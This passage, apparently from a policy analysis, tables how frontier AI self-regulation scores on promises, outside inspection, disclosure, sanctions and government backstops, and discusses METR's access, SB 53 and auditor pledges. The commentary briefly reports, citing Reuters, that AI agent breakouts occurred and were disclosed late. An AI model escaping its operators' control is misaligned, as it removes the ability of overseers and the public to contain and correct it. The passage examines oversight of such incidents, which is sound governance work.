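| Specific promise | Partly: publish a framework, with each company setting its own limits | Partly: clearer duties to publish, but companies can still revise their limits |
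| Outside inspection | No | Partly?: METR has broad access at Anthropic, and evaluators have narrower access at OpenAI |
| Known results | Partly?: mostly what each company chose to disclose | Partly?: more incident reports and outside findings, with large gaps |
| Sanction | No | Partly: fines are available and lawsuits are pending |
| Government backstop | Partly?: general consumer protection law | Partly: courts and the European Commission can restrict some conduct, but no American regulator licenses frontier models |
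| Few similar members | Partly: few leading developers, but they compete | Partly: the same |

The two changes, in inspection and sanctions, happened mainly after the incidents of 2026 or because of new laws. Known results are the hardest feature to code. The public can often see how individual companies have behaved, which would justify a "yes". But according to Reuters, developers have disclosed some agent breakouts weeks or months late, and others only after independent researchers found them.

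The backstop is also less secure than the table suggests, because a federal law could override SB 53. The California Attorney General says he has already opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

A single column doesn't show the large differences between companies. Anthropic could reasonably get a "yes" for outside inspection because of METR's access. Meta and xAI have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. If the auditors check only that each company has a system of controls, those two companies will get a "partly", as Responsible Care did.
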